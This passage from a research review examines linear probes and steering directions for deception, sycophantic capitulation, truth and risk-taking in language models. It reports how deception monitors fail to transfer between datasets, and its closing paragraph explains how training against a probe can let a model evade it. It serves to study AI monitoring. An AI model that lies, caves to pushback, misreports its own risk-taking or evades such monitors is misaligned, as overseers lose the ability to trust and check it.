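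AUROC tended to rise with model size, especially in Llama, but it exceeded 0.98 even in the smallest models, so there was little room for improvement. With the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, the probes flagged fewer than 3% of honest responses in every model above 1 billion parameters. This is good evidence that these particular lies are slightly easier to detect in larger models.

Probes on larger models don't necessarily transfer better. The August 2026 test that found poor transfer between three deception datasets included three Llama models. On held-out examples from the training dataset, AUROC rose from 0.863 at 1 billion parameters to 0.908 at 3 billion and 0.936 at 8 billion. When the researcher trained the probes on role-playing and tested them on sandbagging, AUROC was 0.205, 0.221 and 0.157 respectively, so the largest model's probe was the most strongly reversed.

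### A size trend caused by training data

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, by Kumar, studies Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes were nearly perfect on clean text at every size but did much worse when the style of the text changed. According to a published summary of the paper, the eight styles included pirate talk, Shakespearean English, slang and sarcasm, and the mean AUROC over these styles was 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485, no better than guessing, for the 27-billion-parameter one. These results at first seem to show that larger models are harder to monitor.

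Kumar then trained new probes on clean text plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four. Mean AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 at 4 billion parameters and 0.983 at 27 billion, so the larger model no longer did worse.

Retraining a probe does not change the model, so the activations of the 27-billion-parameter model must already have contained a signal that holds across styles, which the first probe did not use. Training only on neutral text does not favour that signal over cues that distinguish honest from deceptive answers only in neutral text. Training on varied styles makes those cues unreliable and shifts the probe's weights towards signals that work in every style. Kumar therefore calls the inverse trend an artefact of the training data.

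That conclusion seems right for changes of style, but it rests on two model sizes, since Kumar didn't train the improved probes on the other two. It also doesn't explain why the narrow probe failed more badly on the larger model. Perhaps larger models represent a prompt's style and instructions in more detail, which gives a probe more shortcuts to learn. The unseen styles were still new wordings of the same kind of prompted lie. Kumar's probes transferred poorly between domains of deception, and adding styles such as pirate talk to the training data wouldn't necessarily fix that.

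### Text the model did not write

The source of the training text can also distort what a probe learns. Most datasets are off-policy, meaning the probed model reads text that another model or a person wrote. When a model reads a lie, its activations may encode that the statement is false. They may also encode a decision to deceive if the model is telling the lie itself, and that decision could form before the first false word. A probe trained on lies the model only read might never learn to use the activations that encode this decision.

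Off-policy text can also differ from the model's own text in length, wording and the probability the model assigns to it. A threshold that works on one kind of text may therefore fail on the other, even if the probe has learned something about lying.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested how the source of the training text affects probes by having Llama models write their own truthful and deceptive responses to the DolusChat questions. A probe trained on the pre-written responses did badly on the model's own. At thresholds set to catch nearly all lies, it flagged more than half of the truthful responses in the 8-billion-parameter model. In the 70-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on the model's own text did almost as badly on pre-written text. There were far fewer false positives when the training and test text came from the same source.

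The failure runs in both directions, so the main problem seems to be the mismatch between training and test data rather than off-policy data as such. False-positive rates were lowest when both the training and test text were pre-written. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that those responses were shorter and cleaner. The model's "own" responses weren't entirely natural, because the researchers prompted it to lie and kept only the pairs that a judge model had verified.

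Changing the dataset can harm a probe's performance as much as changing the author. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on MASK, in which a system prompt pressures the model to deceive, and on a set of 612 simple factual statements. They tested these probes on DolusChat, setting each threshold to catch 90% of lies. In Llama, the share of honest responses flagged rose from 0.3% for a probe trained on DolusChat to 3.7% for the MASK probe and 14% for the factual one. In Qwen, it rose from 1.9% to at least 43% for the MASK probe. That probe would be close to useless to an overseer who had to review every flagged response, even though it still caught 90% of lies.

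Changing the domain of the data seems to hurt deception probes more than probes for other traits. Kirch and colleagues compared probes for eight behaviours, and AUROC fell most for deception. This may be because researchers usually have to induce deception artificially, and each dataset uses its own way of making the model lie. Natarajan and colleagues found that a deception probe depends heavily on the prompts used to train it.

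Broad off-policy data can still work well, as the FIBS probes showed on trained lies. Only two of the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues probed had written any of the FIBS text, and their shares were 3% and 0.7%. Because the text came from so many sources, no single author's habits or way of inducing lies could serve as a reliable cue. FIBS has much less coverage of reasoning, which appears in only 5.5% of transcripts.

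A probe on one model can also detect deception in another model's text when the transcript itself reveals the deception. Zhang and colleagues probed a GLM model as it read Gemini agents' transcripts. When they broadened the target to include concealment and evasive wording, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% of cases at a 2% false-positive rate.

Off-policy text also complicates comparisons between model sizes. If models of different sizes are given lies that a large model wrote, the smaller ones may lack the information to identify some of those lies as false. Probe performance would then rise with size because larger models encode more facts, even if they don't represent their own lies any more clearly.

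### A direction for giving in

In two studies, Aamir and Bin Adil examined both model size and the causal effect of linear directions on capitulation, a form of sycophancy in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (September 2026), they tested Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B on trivia questions. After a correct answer, the user expressed doubt, claimed expertise, expressed distress, or said that everyone else disagreed. The models switched to a wrong answer in 41.8% and 43.1% of these exchanges, respectively.

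The probe used activations from the last token before the model's second answer. For each question where the model sometimes switched its answer and sometimes kept it, the researchers subtracted the mean activation for keeping from the mean for switching. They then averaged these differences across questions to get the probe's direction. Comparing within each question removes the effect of its topic and difficulty. To test the direction, they left out one question at a time, recomputed the direction from the others, and used it to score the exchanges about the omitted question.

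The AUROC was 0.582 in Qwen and 0.548 in Llama, well below the 0.70 set in advance as the minimum for a usable direction. As a control, the same procedure perfectly distinguished prompts with pushback from prompts without it. This shows that the procedure could find a direction, although detecting whether an objection is present is a much easier task.

In a pilot with 52 exchanges about 13 questions, the direction separated its own training examples with an AUROC of 0.81 and appeared to work at every layer. On questions left out of training, its AUROC was 0.53, close to chance, so the direction had overfit the small training set.

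*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, November 2026) extended the test to eight models and 568 questions, with five wordings of each kind of pushback. The third column of the table gives AUROC at each model's best layer. The last column is based on a separate count of the questions on which either plain doubt or an emotional appeal, but not both, made the model switch. It gives the share of those questions on which the more effective of the two made the model switch.

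| Model | Parameters | AUROC | Share for the more effective pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 0.678 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | 0.632 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B | 0.617 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 0.778 | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14B | 0.720 | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 0.569 | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 0.655 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 0.710 | 70% |

Only the three largest models scored above 0.70. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a usable direction appears between 3 billion and 7 or 8 billion parameters.

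The evidence for a threshold is weak. The smallest Qwen model had only 17 usable questions, and none of the others had more than 84. The two models that appear in both studies scored 0.05 and 0.02 higher in November than in September, and the gap between the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models is only 0.055. The Llama models also aren't independent, because Meta made the two smaller ones by pruning the 8-billion-parameter model and training them to imitate larger models. The jump in Qwen between 3 and 7 billion parameters is more convincing.

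The last column suggests another explanation for the jump. Each question got each kind of pushback only once, so when a model switched its answer to a question in one case and kept it in another, the two cases always involved different kinds of pushback. If plain doubt makes a model switch much more often than an emotional appeal does, a probe can predict many switches just by detecting plain doubt. The share in the last column is at least 70% in all three models that passed and in only one of the five that failed. These percentages cover one of six possible pairings, so they don't show how well such a probe would do overall, but a classifier that used only the type of pushback would have been a valuable baseline.

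Aamir and Bin Adil acknowledge this weakness. They also computed directions separately within each type of pushback, and these all had positive cosines with the main direction, from 0.28 to 0.81. This suggests that the main direction detects more than the type of pushback, although some of the similarity may arise because the directions were computed from overlapping exchanges.

### Does the larger model use the direction?

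Aamir and Bin Adil tested whether the direction has a causal effect by removing it at every layer in three models and counting how often each model switched to a wrong answer on questions not used to find the direction.

| Model | AUROC | Change in switching, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
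| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |

Removing the direction from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen reduced switching by about a quarter, from 17.8% to 13.0%. The model didn't withdraw its answer without giving another more often instead. This is reasonable evidence that the direction plays some part in capitulation, although most of the behaviour survived. Removing a random direction from the same model would have been a better control than removing a failed direction from a smaller one.

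Three models are too few to establish Aamir and Bin Adil's claim that the quality of a probe predicts whether its direction has a causal effect. The interval for the small Qwen includes a reduction as large as the one in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, so the two results don't clearly differ. The Llama result does differ, and its direction had passed the test for readability. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen would have been a useful fourth case, but the researchers had reached their spending limit.

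The models' behaviour also changed with size, but in a different pattern from the probe scores. In the smallest Qwen, pushback turned correct answers wrong at five times the rate it corrected wrong ones. That ratio fell steadily to 0.7 in the largest, while AUROC stayed fairly flat up to 3 billion parameters and then jumped. The improvement in how larger models respond to criticism may therefore have little to do with this direction.

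### Small choices that change the answer

An effect of five percentage points is easy to create or hide by accident. Aamir and Bin Adil found that running a model at lower numerical precision changed about one label in ten, and that software for intervening on activations made Llama 8B start repeating itself in 13% of exchanges, compared with under 1% in ordinary use. This happened equally often whether or not the software was intervening, so it shouldn't have biased the comparison, but the model wasn't behaving normally in that test.

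How replies are graded matters just as much. A model that says "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" has given up the correct answer, but a program that searches for "Mars" will mark the reply correct. In the September study, Aamir and Bin Adil found that this kind of grading underestimated capitulation by 18 percentage points in Qwen and 24 in Llama. They used a language model as the judge instead, after fixing a bug that counted every "INCORRECT" verdict as "CORRECT" because the first word contains the second. They noticed the bug because a 1.5-billion-parameter model appeared to have answered every trivia question correctly.

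Researchers must also decide what counts as giving in, since a model may switch to a wrong answer or withdraw its answer without offering another. On Qwen 1.5B, plain doubt was more effective than an emotional appeal when only switches were counted, but the order reversed when withdrawals were counted too. The raw count of withdrawals included many replies that withdrew nothing, such as a model saying it has no friends after being told that its friends disagreed. Such replies made up 50–99% of that count, depending on the model.

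The researchers tested 1,920 attention heads in the largest model, and the best of so many scores will look high by chance. They therefore compared it with the best score from the same scan on shuffled labels. They found no sign that attention heads held a strong signal missing from the residual stream, which contrasts with Genadi and colleagues' success in steering individual heads. The two studies don't directly conflict, because they used different prompts and read the activations at different points.

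### Does the geometry become simpler?

Few studies compare the geometry of representations across model sizes, and some of the measures don't count the relevant kind of direction. The refusal cones of Wollschläger and colleagues and the deception directions of Boxo and colleagues both seemed to become more numerous in larger models, so neither result suggests that the geometry becomes simpler with size.

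Kumar's results show no steady trend with model size. According to the summary of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, the main axis of variation in the activations separated honest from deceptive answers with AUROCs of 0.61, 0.66, 0.80 and 0.67 in models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

A model's knowledge may matter more than its size. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) took pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." and subtracted one sentence's activation at the final full stop from the other's. The axis along which these differences vary most is the candidate truth direction. Truth labels are needed only to decide which end of the axis means "true". Vicidomini then compared the axis with a logistic regression probe in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

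| Statements | AUROC, single axis | AUROC, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, many of them obscure | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of the CounterFact statements. Vicidomini concludes that truth lies closer to a single direction when the model knows the facts, because the gap between the two methods is smaller for well-known facts. But the gap grows only from 0.051 to 0.062, which is too small a change to be strong evidence when the first row has 45 pairs. The much larger gap in the last row is better evidence that mixing different kinds of statement makes the main axis a poor guide to truth.

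Even that gap doesn't show that truth needs several directions, because logistic regression also reads just one, as it did in Kumar's study.

Vicidomini reports that, within a model family, the gap shrinks as models recall more of the facts. However, larger models don't always recall more. Llama 3.2 1B completed 36% of the statements, slightly more than the larger Qwen model, though the comparison is rough because the two models phrase their completions differently.

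The choice of token had a bigger effect than any of these differences in knowledge. Without the final full stop, the last token is the answer itself, such as "star" or "planet", and the average gap between the methods across six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016. That smaller gap would have made truth look almost one-dimensional, although the axis was partly detecting which word came last.

Training can organise a model's representations of traits in ways that size alone does not. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen had 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters predict 272 real people's answers to six psychological questionnaires from their answers to a seventh. In the larger instruction-tuned models, but not in the base models, the directions for different psychological traits were arranged much as the traits are related in people. The stronger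 this arrangement was in a model, the more the model exaggerated the relations between traits in its answers. The correlation was 0.68, and it stayed about the same after controlling for model size.

### The traits compared

Few studies have tested the same trait at many model sizes with the same data and method. Their results, taken together with those from earlier sections, are mixed.

| Trait | Easier to read in larger models? | Simpler geometry? | More causal force? |
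|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Little evidence | No, perhaps more dimensions | No clear trend |
| Truth | Yes, in Llama 2 | Unclear | No clear change from 13B to 70B |
| Prompted lies | Yes, mostly among weaker models | No sign of it | Little evidence |
| Giving in to pushback | Perhaps, from 7B or 8B | Little evidence | In one of the two larger models tested |
| Uncertainty | Hardly | Little evidence | Little evidence |
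| Awareness of being tested | Depends on the family | Little evidence | Little evidence |

The best evidence that probes improve with model size comes from studies of truth and lying. Marks and Tegmark found that truth probes transferred better between unrelated subjects in the two larger Llama 2 models than in the smallest. Boxo and colleagues found that probes for deceptive arguments were no better than chance at 1.5 billion parameters but 70–80% accurate above 7 billion. Both tasks require the model to recognise that something is false, which small models often can't do.

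Cohen and colleagues found no clear effect of model size on how well their uncertainty probes worked. This may be because the probes predicted each model's own mistakes. A larger model that answers the easy questions correctly makes different mistakes, which may be no easier to predict.

Manek's measurements of awareness of being tested did not fit the proposed power law within model families, which shows the risk of combining data from different families. In two families, the best layer for probing also moved from late to early as models grew. A researcher who probed every model at the same relative depth could mistake that shift for a change in awareness.

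The evidence in the column on causal force is the weakest. Model size doesn't explain why one direction was enough to control refusal in some models but not in others, or why removing the capitulation direction changed Qwen's behaviour but not that of a Llama model of nearly the same size.

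## Whether the model uses the direction a probe reads

Suppose a probe detects deception with an AUROC of 0.99. It is tempting to conclude that the model represents deception along the probe's direction and deceives because of it. That inference has four steps, and each can fail:

1. The examples differ in the trait itself, and not just in topic, wording or format.
2. The direction corresponds to something the model computes, and is not a mixture of cues that happened to suit the probe.
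3. Later layers read that direction when the model produces the behaviour.
4. Changing the activation along the direction changes the behaviour in a predictable way.

Even a direction that passes the standard tests of the last two steps may not be one the model uses.

### A direction that passes every test

Suppose an activation has three entries, (x, y, z). It is (1,1,0) when the trait is present and (0,0,0) when it is absent. Later layers produce the behaviour whenever x + z exceeds 0.75.

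| Direction | Does it reveal the trait? | Does removing it stop the behaviour? | Does adding it cause the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| y | Yes | No | No |
| z | No | No | Yes |
| y and z together, (0,1,1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In ordinary use, this model relies only on x. The entry y copies x but has no effect on the behaviour. The entry z can affect the behaviour, but ordinary text never changes it. The direction (0,1,1) still passes all three tests. Removing it from (1,1,0) leaves (1,½,−½), so x + z falls to ½ and the behaviour stops because the removal pushed z to a value it never normally takes.

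A difference in means would not produce this direction. The difference is (1,1,0), which has no z component because z doesn't vary with the trait. A search for the direction that best controls the behaviour could easily find one that includes z.

Interventions therefore need controls, just as probes do. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probing and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which a dead salmon in a brain scanner seemed to respond to photographs of people because the analysis hadn't corrected for multiple comparisons.

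### Perfect separation of wrong answers

A near-perfect AUROC can establish little, as *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) shows. Zolfaghari made two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, then fine-tuned one copy on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Linear probes distinguished the copies' activations with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 in every model, and in four of the models they reached 1.000 within the first three layers. Before fine-tuning, the best probes had reached only 0.72–0.84.

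As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies on random subsets of data that did not differ in honesty. A probe could tell these apart too, with an AUROC of 0.99–1.00 from the first layer onwards, so fine-tuning leaves a detectable trace regardless of the data. In each model, the direction of this trace had an average cosine below 0.05 with the honesty direction, which Zolfaghari takes as evidence that the two signals are largely separate. But each pair of training runs may leave a trace in a different direction, and the "honesty" direction could be one of these traces. The low cosine does not rule this out.

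In four models, probes trained on one set of questions had an AUROC above 0.99 on exam questions about other subjects, but on paraphrases of questions from that set, the AUROC in all five models was only 0.52–0.59. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on surface phrasing. Phrasing alone can't easily explain these results, though, because the exam questions resemble the training questions even less than the paraphrases do. A probe that detected the fine-tuned copy of the model would transfer to the exam questions, but it should also have worked on the paraphrases if that test compared the same two copies.

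Zolfaghari also steered the honest copies along the direction, using 60 questions at each strength. The share of wrong answers did not rise steadily with strength in any model, and many of the inspected outputs were just a word or short string repeated dozens of times. Zolfaghari draws no causal conclusion, which seems right.

The test was also poor, because the added vectors were as long as a typical activation or twice as long, and in four of the models they were inserted at one of the first three layers, where the probe first reached a perfect score.

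### A scholar in the year 1500

A probe may follow a model's answers closely without reading what produces them. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to take on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. The models then judged 41–89% of the period's false beliefs to be true, compared with 3–6% without the persona. The truth probes also scored these beliefs as more true.

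When Ghosh removed the truth directions, the persona's effect shrank by only 0–13%, even though the model had seemed to adopt a belief and answer accordingly. For example, if a model accepted 60% of the falsehoods under the persona and 5% without it, it would still accept about 53% under the persona after a 13% reduction in the effect.

Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model generates its answer. The probe's scores correlated with the answers at 0.82–0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1–18% of the effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when fine-tuning replaced the prompt.

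The persona seems to change the truth score and the answer through largely separate processes. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less certain of the mechanism. A second copy of the truth information, along directions the probes didn't find, could also explain why removing the directions they did find had so little effect. The result is evidence against these particular directions causing the answers, but it doesn't show that the models answer without using any representation of truth.

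### Reported and actual risk-taking

A trait can also have one direction for what a model says about itself and another for what it does. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models while the models filled in a questionnaire or did a task involving risk. They built steering vectors from several sources and compared each vector's effect with that of random directions.

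| Source of the vector | Changed behaviour | Changed self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking or Big Five personality | In 0 of 40 tests | In 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in the tasks | In all 16 tests | No more than random directions |
| Instructions specific to the task | Weakly | Weakly |

The instruction vectors appeared to be an exception because they affected both. But after Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for superficial word cues, mostly about quantity, those vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, while the vectors built from the models' own choices kept 74%.

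The researchers then added a vector that changed behaviour to one that changed self-report. Reported and actual risk-taking moved together in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the self-report vector, the two measures moved in opposite directions in 69–89% of cases, depending on the model. A model could therefore describe itself as cautious while taking more risks.

The two kinds of vector were nearly at right angles, but a low cosine is weak evidence by itself, as the truth probes showed. The steering results are more convincing because they don't depend on cosine. They may also explain why Frising and Balcells's extraversion direction changed questionnaire answers but had little visible effect on open-ended answers. For monitoring risky actions, it is better to train the probe on actions, since a probe trained on self-descriptions may read the wrong direction.

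### Tracing refusal and sycophancy through a network

Steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, but the added vector might act through parts of the model that don't normally produce that behaviour. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) investigated this in Qwen2.5 7B by tracing circuits, which are sets of connections between a model's components. For both refusal and sycophancy, it looked for the connections that build up the trait's direction and the later connections through which a change along that direction affects the output.

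Almost the whole effect of steering came through 4.1% of the later connections (8,000) for refusal and 4.3% (2,998) for sycophancy.

| Condition | Refusal rate | Sycophancy rating |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 98.4% | 80.2 |
| Full steering against the trait | 3.1% | 38.7 |
| Steering only through the chosen connections | 9.4% | 39.4 |
| Steering only through random connections | 98.4% | 79.7 |
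| Steering with the chosen connections blocked | 98.4% | 80.0 |

To find out whether the sycophancy direction also matters without steering, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ran the model on the same questions under a sycophantic instruction and a non-sycophantic one. They then gave the sycophantic run the other run's score along the direction:

h′ = h⁺ + [v·(h⁻ − h⁺)]v,

where h⁺ is the activation in the sycophantic run, h⁻ is the matching activation in the other run, and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. This is gentler than removal because the new score is one that the model itself produced.

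The experiment measured how strongly the model preferred a stored sycophantic answer to a normal one. Swapping the score along the direction removed 29.7% of the difference between the two instructions. Swapping everything except that score removed 48.5%, and swapping the whole activation removed 80.8%. The direction therefore contributes to sycophancy, but much of the effect lies outside it. The researchers note that these results don't show how many dimensions sycophancy has.

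Refusal looks much simpler. Disabling the 3,000 connections that contributed most to the refusal direction lowered the log-odds of refusing from 4.9 to −9.7. Restoring only the score along that direction raised them to 4.1, recovering 94.2% of the loss.

But the 94% and the 30% measure different things. In the refusal test, the researchers disabled the connections by substituting values from a run in which they had removed the refusal direction, so restoring that direction should repair most of the damage. The sycophancy test used the natural difference between two instructions, which is harder to explain with a single direction. A matching test for refusal would swap scores between harmful and harmless requests. Until someone runs that test, the better evidence that models use a refusal direction is the effect Arditi and colleagues found when they removed the direction in 13 models.

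### One vector, four tasks

In November 2026, Hewitt devised two experiments that make it hard to treat successful steering as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers often treat it that way, reasoning that if adding a vector makes a model's output more negative in tone, the vector presumably represents negativity.

One experiment used gradient descent to learn a single vector v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding v at each strength steered the model towards a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and only towards that task. This violates intensity as scaling, the property that a longer vector in the same direction means more of the same feature.

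In the other experiment, he learned two vectors that each steered the model well on its own task. Their sum steered the model toward a third, unrelated task. If adding vectors combined their effects, the sum should have produced both original behaviours.

One objection is that optimisation can find vectors unlike anything the model produces by itself, as with the entry z in the example above. Hewitt anticipates this objection and rejects it. He sees no reason to call a difference in means more natural than an optimised vector, since averages in high-dimensional spaces are also odd, and he points out that optimised vectors steer better. He invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define it formally.

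A vector could be defined as natural if ordinary text moves activations along it as far as steering does. Hewitt's four strengths might fail that test, but so might many conventional steering experiments, which often use large strengths. The objection also weakens the evidence for the hypothesis, because if a vector can steer a model towards a task without representing the task, successful steering is weak evidence of representation even in the cases that seem to support the hypothesis.

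Shukla gives a further reason to separate the two in *Behavior Is Not Representation*. He decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B into the features of a sparse autoencoder. The feature that matched the concept was among the top twenty in at most 0.4% of cases. The autoencoder may be responsible for some of this failure, because its features needn't be the ones the model uses.

Linear probes can still work when the model responds nonlinearly to a direction, as Hewitt accepts. Suppose a model stores a quantity t as tg, where g is a direction of length 1, and later layers respond differently when t is near 1 than when it is near 2. The response to g is then highly nonlinear, but projecting the activation h onto g, as g·h, still recovers t exactly. Hewitt also allows that the model may respond linearly to some directions, but his experiments show that this can't be assumed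 of a given direction without testing.

Some directions seem to work for both detection and steering. Glover's *Caught and Corrected* reports a difference-in-means direction that detects deception the model chose for itself, with an AUROC of 0.84 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.92–0.97 in three larger models. Adding the direction pushed the models towards honesty even when they were prompted to keep lying, and the effect grew with model size. The direction is therefore useful for control, but adding it can't show whether the models rely on it when they decide to deceive.

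### Circles, cones and cylinders

A model can also use a representation that no single direction captures. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give the clearest case, a circle that represents the days of the week. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. The circle comes close to meeting this definition.

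If day k of the week is at the point (cos θ, sin θ), with θ = 360°·k/7 and Monday as day 0, moving from Monday to Tuesday is a step of (−0.38, 0.78), while moving from Thursday to Friday is a step of (0, −0.87), almost the opposite direction. No fixed steering vector can therefore move every day to the next one. A rotation by about 51° can, and a model could apply it twice to find the day two days after Monday.

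Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for this kind of arithmetic, and their interventions provide evidence that the circle is the basic unit of the computation. They still count the circle as linear in a broader sense, because it lies within a two-dimensional subspace.

The evidence that any behavioural trait has a similar structure is much weaker. The refusal cones of Wollschläger and colleagues have several dimensions, but every direction inside them has the same function, whereas each point on the weekday circle represents a different day. The eleven kinds of refusal that Joad and colleagues studied may not qualify either, because under Engels and colleagues' definition they would be separate features if each reply shows only one kind.

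*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) tries to explain why the same vector for a concept such as "polite" or "safe" works on one input and fails on another. Gao proposes a cylinder with a central axis and a plane perpendicular to it, in which some sectors are sensitive to steering and others aren't. This is a theory of when steering succeeds, and it doesn't show that a model computes with a curved representation of politeness. There is also less reason to expect a circle for politeness than for weekdays, because politeness runs from low to high while weekdays repeat.

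### Which uses need a causal direction

A monitor that flags responses for review needs only a reliable correlate, as does a system that withholds an answer when a probe predicts an error. In the example with three entries, the idle copy y would be good enough for either. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) shows that a correlate can improve a lot without any causal claim. A standard truth probe scored 0.628, not far above chance, on personas that assert falsehoods. Reading the activation at the end of the model's turn raised the score to 0.900. Changes to the prompt format and training data, including questions that force the model to give the opposite answer, raised it to 0.981.

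Such a monitor does need evidence that the correlation holds on the inputs it will receive. Auditing for hidden goals is harder because the auditor has no confirmed examples from the model with which to check this. Evidence that the model uses the direction would give some reason to expect the probe to work in a new situation, but, as with Ghosh's scholars, the behaviour could also arise without it.

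Steering a deployed model requires a direction that changes behaviour, such as the entry z, even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. The developer has to test the exact strength and any combination of vectors that the system will use, because Hewitt's results rule out extrapolating from one strength to another or from two vectors to their sum.

Explanations of a model's behaviour need the strongest evidence. Before saying that a model gave a false answer because it had come to believe it, or refused because it judged a request harmful, researchers must show that the direction mediates that behaviour in ordinary use. Swapping scores between naturally different runs, as Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did for sycophancy, tests this more directly than adding a large vector.

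A probe that reads a mere correlate of a behaviour is riskiest when developers train the model against it. If they penalise y, the model can stop writing this unused copy and behave as before, while the probe reads zero. Penalising x would suppress the behaviour at first, but further training could teach the model to produce it through z.
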